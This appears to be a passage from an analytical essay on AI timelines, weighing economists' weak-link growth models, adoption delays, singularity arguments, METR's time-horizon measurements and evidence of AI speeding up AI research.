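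Fission does not fit this division. The first reactor also depended on a discovery that nobody had made in 1933, but that discovery came within six years. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests dividing the cases by who is forecasting. Its author's impression is that established opinion badly underestimates what will become possible, while futurists judge that better but are often too optimistic about when. Rutherford and Kurzweil fit this pattern well. Simon and Minsky fit it less well, because they were respected scientists who made forecasts like futurists.

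The evidence for all of this is thin. The studies cover a few hundred forecasts, the judges often had to guess what a forecaster meant, and people remember the early cases, especially Rutherford's, because they make good stories. The best-supported pattern is that people forecast information technology better than physical technology, but it comes mainly from two studies. Kott and Perconti say the reasons for it are far from obvious.

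Information technology's tendency to arrive earlier than forecast may also rest on a single case. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), the economist John Kay notes that Kahn and Wiener's institute expected too much in almost every field and too little only in electronics. He suspects that "one extraordinary sector" has misled people about the speed of change in general. Computers, mobile phones and the internet all drew on the same decades of improvement in chips. A forecaster who expects AI to arrive early because information technology usually does is relying heavily on that one trend.

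## The case that weak links will slow transformative AI

Decades of improvement in chips did not make the American economy grow faster. A desktop computer has about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but average income still grows about 2% a year, as it has for 150 years. Electric light, antibiotics and the internet did not change the rate either. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) asks whether anyone who knew in 1970 how cheap computing would become would have forecast such ordinary growth.

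Economists who expect AI to follow this pattern can accept that it will keep improving fast. They argue that an economy also needs work that AI can't yet do, and that this work will limit growth. Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who used weak links to help explain why some countries are poor, has modeled this with his colleague Christopher Tonetti.

### Why automating a task matters

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, treat the economy as a fixed list of tasks, all of them essential. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, so doing more of one task hardly makes up for a shortage of another. Within a single task, however, a machine can fully replace a person. Firms automate the task when

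machine's output / cost of the machine ≥ worker's output / wage

At the switch the two sides are equal, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving much faster than the worker would have. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines in American private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. At that pace, a machine is about twice as productive twenty years after the switch as it would be had it improved only as fast as people, and about six times as productive after fifty years.

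They use this to explain past growth in total factor productivity, which is the growth in output that extra workers and equipment can't account for:

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline combines people's own improvement at their tasks with everything else, such as better-quality products. For private business between 1950 and 2023, the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2% a year. So almost all the growth came from machines improving faster than people. (The official data already exclude the benefits of better education. Without a computer, the authors suggest, today's graduates are probably not much better at inverting matrices than graduates were in 1950.)

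If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, but machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Machine work would have become so cheap that further improvements hardly mattered, and slow human work would have held back the rest of the economy.

The automation rate is the least reliable part of this history. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and estimate how far firms had automated each one by each decade, which they call a "heroic measurement". On these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half that, the minimum advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and the historical case for automation becomes very weak.

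### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones illustrates weak links by asking how much richer the United States would be if it had unlimited software today. Software makes up about 2% of the economy, and his answer is just 2%. That answer assumes an elasticity of 0.5, which is higher than the values in later versions of the model. The table applies the unlimited-input formula to software and to two estimates of cognitive work's share of the economy.

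| Unlimited input | Share of the economy | Gain at elasticity 0.2 | At 0.3 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work, narrow estimate | One third | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Cognitive work, broad estimate | One half | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

The March 2026 version of the paper uses the narrow estimate and an elasticity of 0.3. Jones's article in the Journal of Economic Perspectives that summer uses the broad estimate and gets a gain of 19%, according to Conversable Economist. That gain implies an elasticity of 0.2. The two calculations give nearly the same answer because the larger share offsets the lower elasticity.

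A 19% gain is tiny for unlimited cognitive work, but spread over ten years it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to American growth, nearly doubling it for that decade.

The elasticity matters a great deal, but the evidence that it is low is indirect. Jones and Tonetti cite a survey of estimates that puts the elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, and newer studies that put it between 0.4 and 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. They also cite the fall in computers' share of income from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000. This suggests that the elasticity is below 1, but doesn't show whether it is 0.2 or 0.75.

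### Two scenarios

The table also assumes that unlimited cognitive work would lead to no new inventions. Jones and Tonetti drop this assumption in their full model, where part of the economy's output pays for research. The resulting ideas improve machines a lot and people a little. Better machines take over more tasks and raise output, which pays for more research, a cycle they call a flywheel. But research uses the same output as everything else, so the weak links that slow the production of goods also slow the production of ideas.

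They run the model at two speeds. In the slow scenario, AI continues the historical trend of automation in private business. In the fast one, which Jones calls "Moore's Law everywhere", machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. The table uses figures from Jones's May 2026 talk, which are slightly higher than those in the March paper.

| Year | Slow scenario: growth | Slow: income compared with the old trend | Fast scenario: growth | Fast: income compared with the old trend |
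|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Not given | Not given | 7.3% | 1.5 times |
| 2040 | 2.3% | 4% higher | 13.0% | 3.2 times |
| 2050 | Not given | Not given | Not given | 23.5 times |
| 2060 | 2.6% | 15% higher | Not given | Not given |
| 2080 | 3.0% | 38% higher | Not given | Not given |

At 13% growth, income doubles in less than six years. That would easily count as transformative AI, so this model isn't proof that nothing dramatic can happen by 2040.

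The simulation of the fast scenario starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.7%, which did not happen. It makes more sense to count the years from when machines across the economy begin to improve as fast as computers have. If that began in 2026, growth would reach 13% around 2046.

Jones and Tonetti have also revised their model a good deal in a short time. In January, they used an elasticity of 0.5 and had only one scenario, in which output was 19% above trend in 2060. *Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde 2026) summarizes a talk they gave in February, when full automation still took about two centuries to produce infinite income in the model. (Infinite income is impossible, but its date marks when the model's growth explodes.) The March version added the fast scenario, in which income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. The slow scenario has barely changed, because Jones and Tonetti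 fit it to the same history each time. The timing of an explosion depends mainly on whether that history is still a good guide.

### What would end the slowdown

The model delays an explosion but does not rule one out. The explosion comes late because most of the gains from automation arrive with the last few tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely good at some share of all tasks while people do the rest no better than today. At an elasticity of 0.3, total output rises as follows:

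| Share of tasks that machines do infinitely well | Output compared with today |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35 times |
| 95% | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 7.2 times |
| 99.9% | 19 times |
| 100% | No ceiling |

Jones and Tonetti consider three endings. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually drops to about 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can eventually do everything, growth explodes. In the third case, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, and the outcome depends on the strength of the flywheel, which the authors call Φ. Roughly,

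Φ ≈ [human improvement + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)] / initial growth in total output

When Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In the fast scenario of the March version it is about 2. In the slow one it is 0.95, just short of an explosion, and growth settles at

Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ) = 0.95 × 1% / 0.05 = 19% a year

Even in the slow scenario, growth eventually rises to nearly ten times today's rate, but it reaches only about 3% by 2080. The paths to the three endings look the same for roughly the first 75 years, so growth statistics from that period would be almost no help in predicting which one was coming.

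Even if weak links strongly limit output, people may not keep any tasks permanently. Farboodi, Koh and Xia's *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes a model in which machines eventually do every task, even when tasks are poor substitutes, because machines improve at the next task in line about as quickly as at those they already do.

Weak links also delay the benefits of AI more than its dangers. Jones warns that damaging a single link can cause great harm, so someone who uses AI to attack the financial system doesn't have to wait for machines to learn every other job.

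### Products, habits and institutions

Firms in Jones and Tonetti's model automate a task as soon as a machine can do it more cheaply. Real firms are slower, and two arguments from outside growth theory are about this delay.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make one version of this case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt those products. Methods can improve in months, but adoption depends on how fast people change their habits, companies change their procedures and governments change their laws. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

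"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption will be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of its examples is a tool that American hospitals used to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. An independent test found that it missed two thirds of cases. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on doctors spotting the infection first. Hospitals that know of such failures have good reason to test the next tool slowly.

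Proponents of the weak-link argument cite the electric motor as a historical example. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for factory productivity. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with a motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around production lines.

Adding these delays to Jones and Tonetti's would count the usual slowness of adoption twice, because their automation rate comes from what firms actually did and so already includes it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument matters most for the fast scenario, where the whole economy would have to adopt new machines at the pace of the computer industry.

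Brooks makes a similar argument from the history of deployment. Even software, which costs nothing to copy, usually takes twenty years or more to spread widely. For instance, programmers began developing the free operating system Linux in 1991, but Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. He says hardware takes longer. The technologies that reshaped the world economy, such as sailing ships, home electricity and container shipping, each needed more than fifty years of continuous deployment at scale.

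Brooks's fifty years is a rule of thumb, because he doesn't say what marks the start and end of the period for each technology. Jones prefers to compare AI with the internet, which changed a great deal between 1990 and 2020, and he expects AI to change much more between 2015 and 2045. Thirty years would still be slow by AI companies' standards.

### Capability and output so far

If the economists are right, AI should by now be speeding up particular tasks much more than it raises the output of whole firms. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly fits this prediction. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which AI made people 14 to 56% faster at single tasks. The paper also lists reasons firms can't turn all the time saved into lower costs, including the expense of checking the work, accepting legal liability for it and fitting AI into existing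 systems.

Adoption is growing, though not explosively. The share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to figures in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. This yes-or-no measure would not capture further profit growth at companies that had already reported an effect.

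Software development is the clearest comparison because AI has advanced furthest there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads (reported in MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). This looks like the effect of a weak link, because someone still has to decide what to build, test it and find users.

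The result doesn't show how weak the link is. If the 180% and the 30% applied to the same projects, they would fit an elasticity of 0.5 with coding at 36% of the cost of a release, or 0.3 with coding at half. Some of the gap may also be temporary, because a program started this year may not be released until next year.

Radiology is a slower and perhaps better test. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. Jones notes there are now more radiologists and they are paid more. Reading scans is only part of their job, and automating one part of a job can make the rest more valuable.

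The size of the effects over the next ten years remains uncertain. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Jones and Tonetti report that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices and arrived at 0.7 points. The higher figure is more than half of the average productivity growth since 1950.

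### Objections to the model

Most critics of the model accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they will last. Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. He argues that AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Data ending between 2017 and 2023 would hardly show this change. He expects robots to match typical human workers at general labour around 2030. After that, he says, the elasticity would no longer matter, because machines would also do the weak-link tasks.

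McCluskey is right about how the model works, and he says the model should give growth rates like his when it uses his assumptions. So he and Jones disagree mainly about when machines will be able to do nearly everything. Jones and Tonetti doubt that machines will soon be able to rewire a renovated building or help a patient with dementia through a confused night. McCluskey thinks AI will be better than people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires. His evidence is strongest for cognitive work, where benchmark scores have risen very fast. He extends the trend to physical work and calls most of the remaining problems ordinary hardware engineering. That is hard to reconcile with the trouble robot makers are having with hands.

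He also expects weak links such as energy to remain after 2030. If they do, the elasticity would still matter, because the formula works the same way for scarce electricity as for scarce workers.

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Dominic Coey objects that little in the model is specific to AI. He suggests, among other things, that inventors will concentrate on the bottlenecks because removing them is most profitable, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas improves machines at every task. The model does omit this incentive, but inventors had a similar one throughout the decades that produced the historical automation rate, so that rate already reflects part of the effect.

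Coey would also add digital workers, AI systems that companies can multiply much faster than the human population grows. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines can already replace people completely within a task, so digital workers would change the result only if they could do tasks that ordinary machines can't, or if companies could multiply them faster than other equipment.

Coey's most serious objection may be that AI could change numbers that are fixed in the model. One describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. Jones and Tonetti set it at −2, meaning that new ideas get harder to find as old ones accumulate. If AI helped scientists search and combine earlier work so well that this number rose to −1, the slow scenario's Φ would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, enough for an explosion. But by Jones and Tonetti's rough formula for the date, the explosion would still be more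 than a century away. The objection therefore weakens their claim about the distant future more than their forecast for the next few decades.

Coey was writing about the January version. The March version came out eighteen days after his piece and partly addresses his objection, since its fast scenario allows for a sharp break with history. It doesn't include inventors who aim at bottlenecks, a separate process for improving AI, or a change in how hard ideas are to find. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

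Another objection is that an economy can reorganize around whatever becomes abundant, which a fixed list of tasks doesn't seem to allow for. The introduction to the *'tech economics' directory* on Gwern Branwen's website says automation is slow because companies are built around human workers and have to be redesigned before they can exploit machines. Change may then come abruptly, after years when little seemed to happen. The electric factories fit this description and support both sides, because reorganization removed the bottleneck but took decades.

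Jones and Tonetti have answered part of this objection. In their model, people can invent new ways to do old tasks, as farmers did when they moved from digging by hand to ox-drawn ploughs and then to GPS-guided tractors. They argue that adding new essential tasks could even lower output, because each would be another possible weak link. They also explored a version in which people invent new kinds of goods. It gave many of the same predictions, but they leave a full treatment to later research.

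Income data could show whether such a reorganization is happening. If companies and consumers find enough new uses for AI, its share of income should rise even as its price falls. This happened with computers in the late 1990s, when their share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3%, but the rise lasted only a few years.

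## The case that AI will not repeat the pattern of fusion and robots

Jones and Tonetti's model has no separate process in which AI improves AI. People who expect a singularity think this process will matter more than anything in the model, because a machine that is good at research could design a successor that is even better at it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build such a machine before 2000.

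The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) quoted Good's argument in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. A critic had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Most fusion forecasters have not committed themselves in this way. Vinge also wrote that if he was wrong, hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

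In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil argued that technology in general speeds up because each generation provides tools for making the next, and that when one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. He counted computer chips as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing, after mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors. He later predicted the singularity for about 2045.

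Kurzweil estimated that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He assumed that the rate doubles every ten years and counted every year in a decade at the rate reached by its end. Continuous doubling gives about 15,000 years, which is nearly as dramatic. The bigger problem is that there is no unit for measuring overall progress, so the ten-year doubling time depends on which milestones he chose and how he dated them.

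All three men assumed that designing a better mind doesn't get harder too quickly. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, has questioned this in a passage quoted on Gwern Branwen's website. He calculated that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design only a machine 70% as intelligent as itself.

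His figure doesn't fit his premises, because the team has already built something twice as intelligent as itself. If every generation gets the same time and equipment, the rule should be

next machine = 2 × (current designer)^(1/k)

where the team's intelligence is 1 and k is the power with which difficulty grows. With k = 2, the machines reach 2, then 2.8, then 3.4, and never exceed 4. So Naam is right that this would not produce a runaway. With k = 1, each machine is twice as intelligent as the last and there is no ceiling. But at k = 1.1 the ceiling is about 2,000, so a small amount of extra difficulty wouldn't offer much reassurance. Nobody has measured k.

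### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil's date in MIT Technology Review. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough without much better software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the three ways they considered to get that software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain, or creating something equivalent from scratch.

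Allen and Greaves thought that understanding the brain would take far too long, because each discovery shows scientists how much more they have to explain. They called this the complexity brake. According to extracts in *Existential risk from AI*, they named nuclear fusion, neuroscience and cancer research as fields where discoveries come irregularly and don't accelerate. They were not much more hopeful about building intelligence from scratch. In passages that Wladawsky-Berger quotes, they noted that AI researchers had mostly built narrow systems and failed to combine them into a general one.

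In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, Cannon (2011) replied that engineers could scan and simulate a system without understanding it. Kurzweil did not want to rely on this approach. In a reply quoted in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, he said he wanted to learn how types of neurons work and how the brain's modules connect, and then use that knowledge to develop AI methods.

AI developers have since made most of their progress in another way, by training large neural networks on enormous amounts of text. The networks became good at many different tasks without anyone first working out how the brain does them. So Allen and Greaves seem to have been wrong that such software required a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Kurzweil was wrong about the route too, though his general optimism has held up better. *Technology Forecasting* argues that the failure of one approach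 to AI, such as hand-written rules, doesn't show that the others will fail, and this episode is a good example.

However, it doesn't settle their disagreement about the singularity. Allen and Greaves expected that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether it was near. Language models may also lack something that only an unpredictable discovery can supply.

### The modern argument

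The modern version of the argument relies on measurements of AI and hardly mentions the brain. Its first premise is that capability rises steadily as developers add computing power and improve their methods, which benchmark results from the past few years support well.

The next step is for AI to take over the work of improving AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI but was very unsure of that share. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

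This surprised even some people who take the idea seriously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process Good described.)

The study has serious weaknesses. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In informal polls, employees estimated that the newest model made them up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight. Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant, so the study is evidence that AI speeds up research,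 not that it can do research alone.

The last step replies directly to the weakest-link argument. A better motor can't improve a robot's hand, but a general-purpose AI researcher could work on whichever problem was holding everything else back, then move on to the next. If so, weak links would slow progress only until the AI fixed them.

There is much less evidence for this step. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement, which suggests that AI research has a weak link that AI itself is bad at.

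A plausible reason for this weakness is that reinforcement learning is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as when a scientist chooses a new research direction. Developers have used the method to make models much better at code and mathematics, where software can check the answer.

### METR's time horizons

Many forecasts of AI rely on METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives the same tasks to an AI model, usually six times each. It then fits a curve to the results, which has the form

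chance of success = 1 / [1 + (t / h)^b]

where t is the time a person needs, b describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model should succeed half the time. If b is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of four hours and a 99% horizon of less than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them accurately.

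The time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works, which is usually much less. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so a 50% chance of success does not mean even odds on every task.

The first five rows of the table come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last two from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026).

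| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | Not given |
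| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Not given |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had modestly inflated its recent time-horizon estimates. The choice of tasks affects the estimates more. When METR enlarged its task collection in January, its estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

The doubling time depends on the starting date. In the January release it was 196 days measured from 2019 (about 3.6-fold growth in the horizon per year), 131 days from 2023 (about 7-fold) and 89 days from 2024 (about 17-fold). Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute are close to four months.

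Two independent analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low. The analysis also could not rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would bias the trend itself.

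Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means some of the growth after GPT-4 was easier than it looked, but it can't explain the rise from one hour to more than five during 2025, a doubling about every four months.

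#### The trouble above 16 hours

METR now warns that its time horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its January collection take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the rest. The best models also fail at relatively few of the tasks, so there is little data on where their success rate falls to 50%. One more success or failure on a long task can therefore change the measured horizon a great deal.

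In November 2026 METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some of these abilities still follow an exponential trend, according to Newsroom America, but the models are weaker at judgement than at coding.

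### The comparison with fusion's triple product

Like fusion's triple product, AI's time horizon could rise for decades without producing the transformed economy or much faster research that forecasters expect.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar objection using data from inside OpenAI and Google. He says their models complete much shorter tasks in real work than forecasts based on METR's chart imply. OpenAI's internal horizon for tasks completed with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts predicted. But his evidence includes little or no data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the acceleration. He says Anthropic has not published enough detail.

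The time horizon resembles the triple product in one important way, because both measure the part of the problem that researchers can isolate. The triple product describes the plasma but not the wall, the tritium supply or the turbine. METR measures the time horizon on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs also require knowledge of earlier work, cooperation with other people and decisions that no program can score. In its own experiments, METR found that models do worse on messier tasks and that their results drop substantially when people judge the whole piece of work.

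Both numbers have also become less useful as the technology has improved. The triple product no longer reflects progress at NIF, and METR's original tasks became less informative once models could do nearly all of them.

Partial progress is more useful in AI than in fusion. A reactor with half the triple product it needs sells no electricity, but an AI model that can handle only one-hour tasks is already useful to a programmer. AI has also improved much faster. The time horizon grew about ninetyfold in less than three years, between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Even at the rate of Moore's law, which enthusiasts claim for the triple product, the same growth would take 13 years. Models with a longer time horizon may also help researchers lengthen it further.

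AI is harder to forecast than fusion because nobody knows how long a time horizon transformative AI requires, or whether any time horizon would be enough, whereas physicists can calculate the triple product that a given reactor needs. If transformative AI requires good judgement about goals that nobody can score, a model could have a time horizon of a year on METR's tasks and still not be transformative.

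### Four claimed differences from fusion

People who expect AI to avoid fusion's delays usually cite funding first. AI earns revenue long before anyone reaches the final milestone, so its developers don't have to persuade governments to fund decades of research. Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, and the company has since made a successful stock market debut. But AI still depends on investors' optimism. According to Tom's Hardware, four large technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2026, far more than AI developers earn. If investors lost confidence, progress could slow, though revenue from customers would make a collapse like fusion's in the 1980s less likely.

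AI models are also easier to copy than robots or fusion plants. A developer can give millions of people the same trained model at almost no extra cost beyond the computers that run it, whereas a robot company has to manufacture every hand. Copying also avoids the slow learning from repeated construction that may keep fusion plants expensive. But it does not shorten the wait for the first model that can do a job, and businesses can still take years to change how they work.

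Experiments are also much faster in AI than in fusion. METR can evaluate a new model in one to two weeks, and it published results for eight models between early February and early May 2026. Fusion researchers have to wait decades between big machines. AI's advantage is largest where a computer can check the result immediately. When researchers have to wait months to find out whether an idea was good, a faster model doesn't shorten the wait by much.

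The claim that many routes remain open is the hardest to judge. AI developers have changed routes before, for example from hand-written rules to neural networks that learn. But the leading companies all rely heavily on large language models and reinforcement learning, so they may all face the same obstacle. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). If he is right, the companies are not making many independent attempts. They could still switch to another method far more quickly than fusion researchers could build another tokamak.

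### Current forecasts and what they assume

A time horizon of about 2,000 hours would cover a year of full-time work. Reaching it from 16 hours in March 2026 would take seven doublings. That would happen in late 2027 if each doubling took 89 days, in mid-2028 if each took four months, and around the end of 2029 if each took 196 days. If the starting value were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the mid-2028 date would move by only about five months. Measurement errors therefore matter much less to these dates than whether the trend continues and whether the tasks represent real work.

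The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, also relies heavily on this trend. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The table lists other forecasts made in 2026, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, The Decoder's report on Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, the forecasting site Metaculus, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but each forecaster defines it differently.

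| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 |
| Jack Clark | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first general AI system | October 2032 |
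| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

For the companies' forecasts to come true, AI must overcome its weakness in judgement within about two years. OpenAI said in September that it already had an "automated research intern", but people still set its research priorities. More than half of its successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human help, according to Help Net Security. The companies also have an interest in forecasting early dates, because they need investors as much as Helion does.

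The Institute's dates are later partly because its milestone is much harder. Its AGI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The forecast date therefore depends on the last occupation in which AI reaches that level, much as a machine's completion date depends on its slowest subsystem. However, the median of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which makes it earlier than an unconditional median would be. The experts' median chance of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so the conditional median implies only about a 40% chance by 2050.

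All the forecasts in the table predate METR's study at Anthropic. The Institute surveyed its panel in April and May, and the Metaculus forecasts are from July. Mowshowitz says the study led many people to expect AI advances sooner.

Mowshowitz thinks recent AI progress is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Naam thinks progress is behind the scenario and falling further back. Mowshowitz relies on how fast Anthropic's benchmark scores are rising, and Naam on the length of real tasks that models complete at OpenAI and Google, so both could be right about their own data. Anthropic could help resolve the disagreement by publishing the lengths of the real tasks its models finish without help.

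## Whether computing power and experiments limit how fast AI can improve AI

An AI model that comes up with a better way to train its successor still has to test it, which uses computer chips. Suppose a company had unlimited AI researchers, all as good as its best employees, but no more chips than it has now. Some forecasters think progress would keep speeding up, because better algorithms would get more out of the same chips. They call this a software intelligence explosion. Sceptics think progress would speed up for a while and then stall, because the researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

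No company is in exactly this position. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, so in practice a stall would mean slowing to the pace that new chips allow. The imaginary case is still useful because it separates what AI can contribute to its own progress from what additional hardware contributes.

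### Speeding up part of a research cycle

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to take most of the time. If a share p of the job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

A hypothetical ten-day research cycle has eight days of planning, coding and analysis and two days of waiting for an experiment to run. If AI does the eight days' work 100 times faster, that work takes about two hours and the whole cycle takes 2.08 days, making it 4.8 times faster. Infinitely fast AI would make the cycle only five times faster. With the 100-times speedup, the experiment takes up 96% of the cycle, so halving its length would nearly double the cycle's speed again, to 9.3 times the original.

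Amdahl's law is the weak-link formula for an elasticity of 0.5, with shares of time in place of shares of cost. Anthropic says it has run into this law. As its Claude models wrote more of the company's code, human review became the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI might eventually take over that review.

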